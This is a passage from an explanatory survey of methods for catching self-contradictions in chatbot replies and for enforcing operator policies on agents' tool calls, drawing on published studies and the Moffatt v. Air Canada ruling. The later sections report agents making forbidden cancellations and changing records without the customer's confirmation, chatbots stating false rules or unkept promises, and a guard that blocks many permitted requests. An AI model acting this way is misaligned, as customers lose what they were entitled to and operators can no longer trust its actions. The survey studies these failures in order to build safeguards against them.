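Such a detector is more useful when no single flag has to be right. Across different bots, its average score had a correlation of 0.81 with the rate of contradictions people found. A developer could use that score to judge whether a new version of an assistant contradicts itself more than the old one. Nie and colleagues also used the detector to choose among candidate replies, which reduced contradictions. According to *MoCoRP* (2025), later researchers have mainly used Dialogue NLI, DECODE and similar collections to make chatbots keep to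 an assigned persona.

### Contradictions written by models

Contradictions that people write on request may differ from those chatbots produce by mistake. To study the difference, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, collected replies from eight models. They chose conversations that ended in a follow-up question, such as "Do you do ballet practice often?" after the other speaker had mentioned hurting a toe at ballet. Such questions seem to prompt contradictions. Half of the 50 bot contradictions the team examined in DECODE were answers to a follow-up question.

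Three workers judged each reply. A reply counted as contradictory if at least two of them said so, and as clean only if all three judged it consistent. The finished collection has 10,503 contradictory replies and 17,271 clean ones.

Some of the models' replies contradict themselves within a single message. Asked about a planned trip to a new place, one model wrote that it had been there before and that the place was in a country it had never visited. For seven of the models, between 8% and 24% of contradictory replies had this fault, compared with none of 200 human-written ones. A filter that compares a reply only with earlier messages could miss it, so the filter should also compare the reply's sentences with each other.

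The models' contradictions were also more ambiguous than those written by humans. In one example, a speaker has just had a promising interview and says it went well "because they called me back to set up an interview". This is a contradiction if there was only one interview, but it makes sense if there will be a second. When one worker saw a contradiction in a reply, the other two agreed 78.4% of the time if a human had written it, but only 30.4% of the time if a model had. No detector can match everyone's judgement on such cases.

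Sato and colleagues trained one detector on human-written contradictions from DECODE and another on an equal number of examples from their own collection. When they tested on a model's replies, they left that model's replies out of the training data.

| Test | Trained on human-written contradictions | Trained on models' contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written (DECODE) | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| Models' replies, lowest to highest of eight | 54.0% to 65.5% | 69.0% to 80.0% |
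| DECODE's conversations with bots | 74.9% | 78.7% |

The middle row exaggerates how badly a detector trained on human-written examples does on real chatbots, where it appears nearly useless, because of how the team collected the replies. To find contradictions efficiently, they drew 100 candidate replies from a model each time and used Nie and colleagues' detector to pick one that it scored as likely to be contradictory. The clean replies in the test are therefore ones that a very similar detector had wrongly flagged, so another detector with the same training was bound to do poorly.

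DECODE's conversations with bots didn't go through this selection, and the gap on them is less than four points. A detector trained on all of DECODE, which is about twice as much data, scored higher, at 82.9%. Sato and colleagues suggest that this is because DECODE's training and test dialogues are both conversations between strangers. Training on models' own mistakes probably helps, but by less than the middle row implies.

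The base rate of contradictions in the collection also varies widely between models. About 3% of the labelled replies from ChatGPT, the most capable of the eight models, were contradictory (113 of 3,798), compared with between 31% and 58% for the other seven. These rates are inflated because the team looked for conversations and replies likely to contain contradictions. Still, an operator who replaces an old chatbot with a better one should expect fewer contradictions, so a larger share of the same filter's flags will be wrong.

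### VISTA: a running store of claims

A general language model can judge contradictions without special training. The simplest way is to give it the conversation and ask. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, a paper accepted for the ACL conference in 2026, divide the work into steps instead:

1. A language model splits the assistant's reply into separate claims, including ones that the reply takes for granted.
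2. It checks each claim against a reference text and a store of claims from earlier replies.
3. It sorts the claims it couldn't verify into four groups: opinions and personal statements, contradictions, claims that lack evidence, and admissions of not knowing.
4. The software adds the verified claims, opinions and personal statements to the store, ready for the next reply.

The store would hold "The assistant is a program" and "The assistant has never eaten anything" from the assistant's first message to Maya. When the soup story comes up, step 1 extracts "The assistant ate soup at Casa Olmo last week", and step 2 compares it with those entries. Each claim is a complete sentence, so "No, never" would be stored as "The assistant has never eaten at Casa Olmo". This handles the short answers that DECODE's pairwise detector fails on.

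Lewis and colleagues tested the method on 500 dialogues from Sato and colleagues' collection, 250 with contradictions and 250 without. They compared the standard version, a version that also reads the full conversation in steps 2 and 3, and a plain judge, which is the same language model without the steps. The table gives F1 scores.

| Language model | VISTA | VISTA with the conversation | Plain judge |
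|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen-32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama-8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |

Claims lose too much context when they are isolated. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says its brother lives out of town and later says its brother lives in the city. As separate claims, these could be about two brothers, but in the conversation they are clearly about one. GPT-5 caught 86.4% of the contradictions with the conversation but only 15.2% without it, perhaps because it avoided reporting conflicts that had an innocent explanation.

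When GPT-5 was given the conversation, it gained almost nothing from the store of claims. Removing the store lowered its F1 from 86.1 to 85.1, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 72.7 to 50.0. Weaker models seem to need the relevant earlier statements picked out for them, while stronger ones can find them in the text. The plain judge's F1 of 67.0 with Llama-8B is misleading because that model labeled nearly every dialogue contradictory. It caught 94.4% of the contradictions with a precision of 51.9%, which is about what flagging every dialogue would achieve.

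These results seem to reverse DECODE's conclusion that a detector should look at one pair at a time. This is probably because RoBERTa was trained for the task on dialogues with artificial endings and learned a shortcut from them, whereas a general language model that is only prompted for a verdict gets no such training. For an operator with a strong model, the whole conversation is now the better input.

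VISTA evaluates conversations after they have finished, and it took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes per dialogue in its most demanding test. The plain judge would suit a live filter better because it needs only one call to the model.

### The same arithmetic with a better judge

GPT-5 as a plain judge had a precision of 91.6% and a recall of 86.8%. It caught 217 of the 250 contradictions and wrongly flagged about 20 of the 250 clean dialogues, or 8%. If these error rates carried over to a service in which 4.3% of replies are contradictory, as in DECODE's conversations, then out of 10,000 replies:

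- 430 would be contradictions, and the judge would catch about 373 of them.
- 9,570 would be clean, and the judge would wrongly flag about 766 of them.

About 33% of its flags would be right, compared with 25% for the DECODE detector. This improvement is much smaller than the balanced test suggests. At a base rate of 8.5%, about 50% of its flags would be right, but at 1% only 10% would be.

The error rates may well be different in a live service. An older detector had marked all the clean test replies as suspicious, which makes them harder to classify than ordinary replies. But all three workers had agreed that these replies were clean, and the collection leaves out replies that only one worker had flagged. A live service has plenty of those borderline cases, so its false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than 8%.

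The GPT-6 models have since replaced GPT-5. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared one of them, gpt-6-sol, with cheaper models that output only a verdict and a probability. The tests used texts such as summaries and answers to questions, so the results are only a rough guide to conversations. At detecting statements that conflict with a source text or lack support in it, gpt-6-sol and the cheaper model pplx had almost the same *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of bad items judged correctly and the share of good items judged correctly.

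| Model | Balanced accuracy | Wrongly flags good items | Misses bad items | Precision if 4.3% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 82.65% | 28.8% | 5.9% | 13% |
| pplx | 82.66% | 3.2% | 31.5% | 49% |

The figures in the last column again rest on the assumption that the error rates carry over. Although the scores are nearly equal, the cheap model is probably the better choice for booking confirmations, where false alarms do the most harm. It also takes about a third of a second per check, compared with two seconds for gpt-6-sol.

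gpt-6-sol was better at detecting contradictions within a single text, with a balanced accuracy of 77.1% against 73.3%. Neither figure is high, and these models are still worse at finding two statements that can't both be true than at checking a statement against a source.

### When the user changes a booking

All of these detectors look for replies that differ from what the assistant said before, but sometimes the reply should differ. Suppose the assistant has told Maya, "Your table is at 19:00." She writes, "Make it 19:30," and the assistant changes the booking and replies, "Your table is at 19:30." A pairwise detector compares only the assistant's two statements. Dialogue NLI creates contradictions by changing a number in a sentence, so a detector trained on it would probably flag this correct confirmation.

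*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) addresses this with a *revision guard*. The system evaluates conversations rather than filtering them live. It uses a language model to turn each message into triples like those in Dialogue NLI, then stores them in a graph along with when each fact appeared. The language model also labels each fact as exclusive, meaning only one value can hold at a time, or additive. The time of a booking is exclusive, but the genres a person likes are additive, so "I like thrillers" doesn't contradict "I like comedies".

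A series of fixed rules then compares new facts with old ones. The rules look for a negation that has appeared or disappeared, for opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", for different numbers, and for different values of an exclusive fact. Before they run, the revision guard checks whether the user has asked for a change. If so, it removes the facts that the user wanted to change from the comparison:

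facts to compare = all earlier facts − facts the user has revised

In Shil and Samui's example, a user describes a coffee brand with the slogan "Morning Spark: Fueling your day" and then asks the assistant to change it to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind". The guard sets the old slogan aside, so the rules don't flag the new one as a contradiction.

The guard recognises a request for a change by a published list of words: "change", "replace", "update", "switch" and "instead". "Please change the time to 19:30" would activate it, but "Make it 19:30" contains none of these words. In that second case, the rule about numbers would probably apply, with a confidence of 0.92. The consistency score would fall to 0.08, and the system would mark a correct confirmation as a failure.

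Adding "make it" to the list would fix this case but not many others, such as "Half seven would suit us better". The guard also has to set aside only the fact the user revised. If Maya asks for a table by the window instead, the assistant may change where she sits, but a reply that also changes the number of guests from two to three is still wrong. Shil and Samui list misread revisions among their system's failures, and only one of their six diagnostic conversations tests the guard. They report that errors in extracting facts are the most common source of trouble, which fits the finding from Dialogue NLI that comparing facts is the easy part.

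The guard reads only the user's message, so it doesn't cover an assistant that corrects itself. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells Maya that she can cancel until seven, then later writes, "I'm sorry, I was wrong earlier. Free cancellation ends at five." A filter that blocks this reply for contradicting the earlier one would leave Maya with the wrong deadline. The filter needs to allow replies that openly withdraw an earlier claim, preferably after checking the new claim against the operator's rules.

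### When the user doesn't mention the change

Users can also contradict themselves. Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, published in September, compare each new user message with what the user has already asked for. They distinguish three cases, which look like this once Maya has her table at seven:

| Maya's next message | Type | A suitable response |
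|---|---|---|
| "Is there anywhere to park?" | Normal dialogue: fits her earlier requests | Answer the question |
| "Make it half past seven." | Explicit revision: replaces an earlier request | Move the booking and confirm the new time |
| "We're coming from a film that ends at quarter past seven." | Implicit conflict: clashes with an earlier request without withdrawing it | Ask whether to move the booking |

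Under their definition, a user can revise a request by giving a new value, so "Make it half past seven" counts as a revision even without a word such as "change". That suits bookings better than a list of trigger words. A filter could use the label directly. After an explicit revision, it would accept a reply with the new time, and in the other two cases it would treat an unexplained new time as a possible contradiction.

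The remark about the film is the difficult case. Maya hasn't asked for anything, and a reply such as "Enjoy the film, see you at seven!" agrees with the dialogue state and with everything the assistant has said, so no check on the assistant's consistency would stop it. In Wang and colleagues' example, a user asks for a trip suitable for a wife and children and later requests a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. An assistant that simply adds both to the plan follows the latest instruction but makes the trip unsuitable for the family.

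Current models usually miss such conflicts. Wang and colleagues first gave 16 models 60 conversations with an implicit conflict and let them reply as usual. On average, the models mentioned the conflict in about 20% of their replies, and the best model did so in 32%. The team then asked the models to sort messages into the three types, using 300 conversations with 127 implicit conflicts.

| Model | Share of implicit conflicts found |
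|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6, the best model without special training | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained for this task | 84% |

The models mostly misclassified the conflicts as normal dialogue. The last row is a small model the team trained on about 2,500 artificial examples. To create each example, a language model listed the requirements still in force in a real conversation, including unstated ones such as a trip being suitable for children. It then generated a new requirement that clashed with one of them and wrote a natural message that implied it. A further check confirmed that the two requirements clashed. When the team judged only the finished conversation, the share of conflicts the trained model found fell from 84% to 24%.

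The small model had an advantage because it was trained on examples labelled under the same definitions as the test. The conversations also came from users of general chatbots, not from people booking tables. The model is still practical because, with 4 billion parameters, it needs little enough computing power to run on every message. An operator would need to train it on booking conversations with conflicts such as a late film or a vegetarian guest at a steakhouse.

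The base rate matters here too, because more than 40% of the test conversations contain an implicit conflict, but very few messages to a restaurant will. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of normal messages, an assistant that always asked for confirmation would ask Maya an unnecessary question about once every twenty messages. This is less serious than blocking a correct reply, since she can answer "No, seven is fine" and keep her table.

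## Checking task replies against records and rules

A detector that compares two statements in a conversation has to interpret both, but during a booking it can often compare a reply with a database entry and only has to interpret the reply. If a draft reply calls Casa Olmo expensive and the entry under "price" is "cheap", a program can find the conflict without judging whether the two words sound compatible. The hard part is working out which row and column the reply refers to.

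### CI-ToD: three labels for each reply

Qin and colleagues gave this job to language models that read the database as text. Their dataset, CI-ToD, has 3,190 dialogues adapted from an existing collection on three subjects, including directions to places such as petrol stations. They cut the original dialogues off after each system reply in turn, making that reply the one to check, and dropped empty replies such as "Thanks". After the team planted contradictions, three people labelled every example for conflicts with the user's current request, the earlier dialogue and the database. Two new annotators later relabelled 1,000 examples, with an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

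The team trained eight models and tested them on 318 dialogues. The best model was BART, a general language model from the same period as the RoBERTa detectors for DECODE.

| Measure | BART | People |
|---|---|---|
| F1, conflict with the current request | 74.4 | 96.2 |
| F1, conflict with the earlier dialogue | 51.0 | 80.5 |
| F1, conflict with the database | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| All three labels right | 51.3% | 93.2% |

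The last row is a strict measure because all three labels must be right. A model that got each label right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all three right in only 51% of cases. An output filter mainly needs to detect any conflict, so BART may be more useful than its headline score suggests.

Conflicts with the earlier dialogue were the hardest for both people and BART to detect. Qin and colleagues attribute much of BART's difficulty to resolving references. When a user writes "can i have the address", for example, the model has to find the restaurant in an earlier turn before it can judge the answer.

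The models also had trouble with large databases. In one example with 49 rows, BART reported a database conflict that wasn't there. Most of the models could read only 512 tokens, but Longformer, which the team allowed 3,000, got all three labels right slightly less often than BART (49.7%), so the token limit can't be the whole explanation. A database query finds one row among 49 as reliably as one among three.

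### Inconsistencies and failed bookings

In *Defining And Detecting Inconsistent System Behavior in Task-oriented Dialogues*, Schaub, Hudeček and colleagues (2021) studied 3,232 English conversations between people and a restaurant system. Their pattern-matching rules for eight kinds of fault flagged 3,760 of 29,939 turns, or about one in eight.

| Fault | Turns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1,360 | The user has to say "gastropub" twice |
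| Misunderstood intention | 783 | Asked where a restaurant is, the system calls it great |
| Incomplete answer | 780 | Asked for phone and address, the system gives only one |
| Misunderstood goodbye | 275 | The user says goodbye and the system recommends a restaurant |
| Wrong value | 245 | Asked for Mediterranean food, the system reports no Jamaican restaurant |
| Wrong database search | 242 | The user says "south" and the system searches every area |
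| Ignored negation | 64 | Told "no french food", the system offers French restaurants |
| Insult from the user | 11 | The user swears at the system after a misunderstanding |

Several of these errors would pass a check that only compares values. A reply may give the correct phone number but leave out the address the user asked for, so the filter also needs a list of what the user requested. When the chatbot runs the wrong search, the error is in the software call, and the reply that follows may still describe the results accurately.

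Of the 502 failed conversations, 420 contained at least one flagged turn. Conversations with a flagged turn failed about 20% of the time, compared with 7% for the others. Schaub and colleagues warn against treating this link as causal. Poor speech recognition, for example, could produce both the odd replies and the failure.

The labels are also rough. Two linguists checked 150 turns and found that the rules had labelled 79% of them correctly, which is low given that the rules left 87% of all turns unflagged. The team then trained a GPT-2 model on the labels, and it matched them 99.9% of the time when given the full history. This shows that GPT-2 can learn to imitate the rules, including their mistakes, but it is little evidence that GPT-2 can recognise an inconsistent reply.

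### Solving a reply like a puzzle

A *constraint satisfaction problem*, like a sudoku, has blanks to fill, a list of allowed values for each blank, and constraints on how the values combine. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) treats a task dialogue as such a problem. A program called a solver finds the combinations that satisfy every constraint, and the dialogue is consistent if its own values form one of those combinations.

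Suppose the booking service's database has three restaurants.

| Name | Area | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casa Olmo | north | Spanish | cheap |
| El Faro | north | Spanish | expensive |
| Han | north | Korean | cheap |

Maya asks for Spanish food in the north, and the assistant drafts, "There are three Spanish restaurants in the north." Her message supplies two variables, x₁ = Spanish and x₂ = north. The draft supplies three more: x₃ = three, x₄ = Spanish and x₅ = north. The constraints are:

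- **Kind of value:** x₁ and x₄ must be types of food, and x₂ and x₅ must be areas.
- **Agreement between turns:** x₄ = x₁ and x₅ = x₂.
- **Count:** x₃ = the number of rows with food x₄ and area x₅.

The draft gets only the count wrong, since the table has two Spanish restaurants in the north. The solver finds two valid combinations, (Spanish, north, two, Spanish, north) and (Korean, north, one, Korean, north). The first requires one change to the draft and the second requires three, so the smallest correction is to replace "three" with "two".

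The method also requires values listed together in a sentence to differ, zero rows for a statement that no restaurants match, and at least one row for a statement that some do.

The smallest correction can be the wrong one. If the draft had been "There is one Korean restaurant in the north", making it answer Maya's request would take two changes, "one" to "two" and "Korean" to "Spanish", but changing Maya's own word from "Spanish" to "Korean" would take only one. A live filter should therefore let the solver change only the assistant's values. It would also need a way to rewrite the sentence, because the solver corrects values but not grammar.

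Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 dialogues from MultiWOZ, half of which they had made inconsistent by changing values at random.

| Source of the variables | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The dataset's own annotations, whole dialogue | 91.6% |
| The dataset's own annotations, each turn separately | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o, whole dialogue | 75.9% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% |

The solver applies its constraints exactly, so most of the loss in the automatic version comes from GPT-4o misreading which values the dialogue contains, the same weakness as in Dialogue NLI. If the automatic version's errors fell equally on both halves of the test, it would wrongly flag about 24 of every 100 sound dialogues, far too many for a live service. Even the 91.6% may be slightly too high, because the team had removed about a tenth of the original dialogues as faulty before the test, partly based on the same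 solver's results.

### What placeholders prevent

An assistant's design can rule out some errors, so no detector is needed for them. In a delexicalised reply, the model writes placeholders instead of values, as in "[name] is a [price] [food] restaurant, and its number is [phone]", and a program fills them in from one database row. The model therefore can't get a digit of the phone number wrong or invent a restaurant.

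Other errors remain:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The program uses the wrong row | Maya wants somewhere cheap and gets El Faro, with El Faro's correct phone number |
| The program mixes two rows | Casa Olmo appears with El Faro's number |
| The model picks the wrong placeholder | Maya asks for the phone number and gets the address |
| The words around the placeholder are false | "There are no [food] restaurants in the area" |
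| The row is out of date | Casa Olmo changed its number last week |

The recommendation of El Faro is the most deceptive of these because every statement in it is true, so comparing the reply with El Faro's row would reveal no error. The filter has to compare the row with the dialogue state, where price = cheap. It can do this exactly if the program records which row it used.

Labruna and colleagues give an example in which the fixed words around a placeholder are false. With "italian" inserted, the reply tells the user that there are no Italian restaurants in the area, although the database lists two.

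Their experiments also show why a program should fill in the values. They removed the values from 950 dialogues and asked language models to insert suitable ones from a database. GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, produced a fully consistent dialogue only 14% of the time. The test was strict because the models also had to fill in the user's turns, and one wrong value made the whole dialogue count as inconsistent. About 42% of individual values were right. In the earlier study by Labruna and Magnini, 56 of 131 dialogues had no valid solution, but GPT-3.5 filled in values anyway. It got about 27% of the 75 solvable dialogues entirely right.

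### Checking an action before it runs

The τ-bench tests measure how well assistants follow an operator's rules when they change records through tool calls. The current version, τ²-bench, has 50 tasks for an airline, 114 for a shop and 114 for a phone company, with a language model simulating the customer. The assistant succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state and gives the customer the information the task requires. Some tasks require the assistant to refuse the customer's request.

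The software behind the tools may not enforce the rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that the airline's policy document warns twice that the booking software doesn't check the cancellation rules. If the assistant requests a forbidden cancellation, the software carries it out.

IBM's ToolGuard puts a check in between. In the airline's rules, a customer can cancel within 24 hours of booking or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, an economy ticket requires travel insurance, and in every case the customer must first confirm. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, turn such text into a program in these steps:

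1. A language model finds the passages that apply to each tool, here the cancellation tool, and splits them into separate rules.
2. It writes examples that obey or break each rule, such as cancelling an uninsured economy ticket 36 hours after booking.
3. It writes code for each rule and revises it until the code handles the examples correctly or it runs out of attempts.
4. In live use, the code runs before each tool call. If it finds a violation, it stops the call and returns an explanation to the assistant.

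On 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden, ToolGuard raised the success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks completed correctly in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. When the whole process was automatic, the guard code passed only 75% of the team's hand-written tests. In the more recent *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, 16 rules that a model compiled in a single step gave the right verdict on 32 of 33 such tests, though the two sets of tests differ. Developers can try ToolGuard through Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*, which generates guard code from rules in ordinary language.

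Testing only on requests that the assistant should refuse misses the main risk, which is that a guard may also block permitted requests. A guard that blocked every call would score very well on such a test. In later results on all 50 airline tasks, with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 as the assistant, ToolGuard raised success on forbidden requests from 86.5% to 96.9% but cut success on permitted ones from 43.3% to 21.2%.

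### Rules that depend on the conversation

A program can tell from the booking record whether 24 hours have passed, but whether the customer has confirmed a cancellation depends on the conversation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) draws a similar contrast between the airline tasks, whose rules depend on things like the customer's stated reason for cancelling, and the shop tasks, whose rules depend on the status of an order.

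In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) count 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as dependent on the dialogue or on earlier lookups. Zwerdling and colleagues describe guards that can read the chat history, but Kang and colleagues say the code ToolGuard generates never receives it. PolicyGuard instead has a language model read the conversation, the rules and a checklist before every call that would change a record. If something is missing, it blocks the call and gives the assistant a next step, such as asking whether the customer wants insurance.

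To test how much the conversation matters, the team ran a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist and hid the dialogue from it. The assistant then completed none of 104 attempts at permitted changes, compared with 26% when the guard could read the dialogue. Without the customer's messages, the guard could not recognise a genuine confirmation.

PolicyGuard still acts only when the assistant tries to change something. That is too late for some of the phone company's procedures, in which the assistant has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do on their own phone and check the result, perhaps without changing the account. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) turns the rules into a flowchart. Before the assistant answers each message, a language model finds the earliest unfinished step and prompts the assistant to do it.

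The table shows results with GPT 5.4 as both assistant and checker. The last three columns count a task only if the assistant succeeded in all four attempts.

| Guard | Airline, forbidden requests, one attempt | Airline, permitted requests, one attempt | Airline, all four | Shop, all four | Phone company, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 52.0% | not tested | not tested |
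| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44.2% | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 97.9% | 58.7% | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide's large gain on the phone company tasks fits the explanation about procedures. On the shop tasks, none of the guards made much difference. The choice of assistant can matter as much as the guard. In the PolicyGuard tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a guard completed 72% of the airline tasks in all four attempts, a much higher share than GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuide. Both models date from March 2026, and newer ones may need less help.

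PolicyGuide is also only advisory. It removes the first premature change after each user message, but if the assistant ignores the advice and immediately tries again, the call goes through. An operator that has to prevent certain actions needs a guard that stops every attempt.

### What a proof covers

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and test every proposed tool call against them. They proved that the checking program allows a call only if the call satisfies the formal rules. The program refuses calls when data is missing. It also ignores approvals that the assistant merely asserts and looks for a recorded confirmation of the exact change.

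With five Qwen models as assistants on τ²-bench, at least 33 forbidden calls went through without LeanGuard and none with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without explanation, and to 70.9% when it told the assistant which rule the call had broken. LeanGuard most often stopped calls for lack of authority. In 338 cases, the assistant had tried to change a record without the customer's confirmation.

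The largest of the five Qwen models also judged all the conversations, including its own, against the original written rules. It found violations in 6.5% of them when the guard explained its refusals, down from 9.7% without the guard. The judge makes mistakes, but the written rules also differ from the Lean version. The Lean version covers only the rules that a check on tool calls can enforce, and a proof can't show that someone translated those rules correctly.

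Proofs also depend on accurate inputs. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies its policy code in advance but uses a language model to fill in the code's inputs during the conversation. If that model records a confirmation that Maya never gave, the code will follow its rules and approve a booking she didn't want. In *NOMOS* (2026), people help a language model translate the rules into logical formulas, and a solver checks each call against them. For consent, an operator can avoid relying on a model's interpretation by showing Maya the booking details with a "Confirm" button. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a general mechanism for this, which pauses a sensitive call until someone approves it.

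LeanGuard can also search for a similar call that the rules allow, much as the constraint solver looks for the smallest correction. For 88 of 252 calls that it had refused because of a particular value, it found an alternative and proved that the rules allowed it, typically in about 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded refusals, not in live conversations. The search needs a definition of which changes preserve the user's intention. If a restaurant accepts at most eight guests and Maya asks for a table for ten, the nearest permitted booking is a table for eight, which is too small for her group.

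### Promises in the reply

An assistant can break the rules without calling a tool. Kang and colleagues note that PolicyGuard doesn't check a promise of a refund if the assistant never makes the call to issue it. Guards on tool calls can also miss wrongful refusals. If the assistant tells Maya that she can't cancel when she can, it makes no call for the guard to inspect.

The filter therefore has to check the reply as well, after the tools return their results. It compares different things for different kinds of statements.

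| Statement in the draft | What the filter needs |
|---|---|
| "Your table is now at half past seven." | A successful change in the tool results, with the time 19:30 |
| "Casa Olmo is cheap." | Casa Olmo's database row |
| "You can cancel free of charge until five." | The cancellation rule and the time of the booking |
| "I'll let the kitchen know about the nut allergy." | A tool that can send the message, and a record that the assistant used it |

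A placeholder for the time would remove the risk of a wrong number in the confirmation, but the filter would still have to check that the change had succeeded. The promise about the allergy is the most dangerous of the four because it sounds helpful and contradicts nothing in the database. If the assistant cannot contact the kitchen, nobody there will hear about the allergy.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

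*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a chatbot reply that misstated the operator's own rules. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it didn't accept such requests after travel.

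Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto and later one back, then applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

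A guard on tool calls would have had nothing to check, because the chatbot only gave information. The reply was polite, and nothing in the decision suggests that it contradicted anything earlier in the chat. To stop it, a filter would have needed three things:

- the current bereavement rule, including the ban on applying after travel;
- a way to recognise that the 90-day instruction was a claim about that rule, and that it implied the opposite;
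- a decision by Air Canada about which text was authoritative when the chatbot and the webpage disagreed.

Catching the error wouldn't have required Moffatt's booking or proof of the death, since the statement was wrong for every customer. The airline could have found it before anyone asked, by comparing the chatbot's standard answers with the pages they linked to. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the statement may have come from a script, as Olive's birthday jokes did, or from a language model.

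A check for contradictions would also have let through a reply that left out the ban. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the death, and an employee quoted a fare of about $380 for each flight. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply afterwards. To catch such omissions, the operator has to list what an answer must include, such as the deadline whenever someone asks about bereavement fares.

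Maya's cancellation deadline depends on the time of her booking. Free cancellation requires two hours' notice, so if her table is at seven, she can cancel until five. If she moves the table to half past seven, the deadline moves to half past five. A filter that stored "five o'clock" as the rule would then block the correct answer, so it has to store the two hours' notice and read the time of her booking from the database.

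## What happens to a reply that is flagged

If a filter blocks the correct cancellation deadline, Maya gets no answer, so the operator has to decide what the system does after it flags a reply. The decision affects good replies as well as bad ones, because at realistic base rates a large share of flags are false alarms. The system has six main options.

| Option | Cost in chat | Cost in a task |
|---|---|---|
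| Pick another candidate | Some extra computing, perhaps a duller joke | The replacement may pass only because it leaves out or changes a fact |
| Generate again | A delay | A delay, and a repeated action if the software reruns the whole turn |
| Rewrite the reply | A change of meaning, which is often harmless | A changed time, price or number |
| Send a canned reply | The conversation goes flat | The user doesn't get the information she asked for |
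| Ask the user | An odd question | One extra message |
| Hand over to a person | Staff time spent on small talk | Staff time and a wait |

### Picking another candidate

If the system has already drafted several replies, it can discard the flagged one and send another. *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2020) presents MISSA, a chatbot that does this with rules. MISSA poses as an Amazon customer to waste scammers' time and learn their names, addresses and phone numbers.

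MISSA generates several candidate replies for each turn. It labels each sentence with its purpose, such as asking for information, and its subject, such as a phone number. A few rules then remove unreasonable candidates, including any that ask for information the scammer has already given.

Maya's assistant could use the same rule. Once the dialogue state holds people = 2, the filter would drop any candidate labelled as asking for the number of guests. This would block "And how many of you are there?", which DECODE's pairwise detector misses. But the rule depends on correct labels. MISSA's classifiers identified a sentence's purpose correctly 84% of the time and its subject 77% of the time, so if their errors were independent, both labels would be right for only about 65% of sentences.

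Fifteen students played scammers and had 45 conversations with each version of the chatbot. Conversations averaged 14.9 turns with the filter and 9.9 without it. The students rated engagement at 3.69 with the filter and 2.87 without it, and MISSA obtained an average of 1.294 of the three personal details, compared with 1.000. The filter may not account for all of the improvement, because the two versions may have differed in some other way. The version without the filter was also worse at predicting human-written text, which a filter applied after generation shouldn't affect.

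### When the detector marks its own work

A contradiction detector can also choose among candidate replies. Nie and colleagues tested this with the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot and their best DECODE detector. The chatbot wrote new replies to earlier conversations. Half of these conversations had originally led to a contradiction, so the contradiction rates below are much higher than in ordinary use.

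They generated candidates in two ways. *Beam search* extends several of the most probable drafts in parallel, and *top-k sampling* picks each token at random from the *k* most probable ones (here, *k* = 40). The table shows the share of final replies that contained a contradiction, according to the detector and to people.

| Method | Detector's count | Human count |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1% | 38.3% |
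| Beam search, detector chooses | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Top-k sampling | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| Top-k sampling, detector chooses | 1.1% | 25.6% |

With top-k sampling, the detector flagged 96% fewer contradictions, but people found only about a fifth fewer. At least 24.5% of the final replies must have been contradictions the detector didn't flag.

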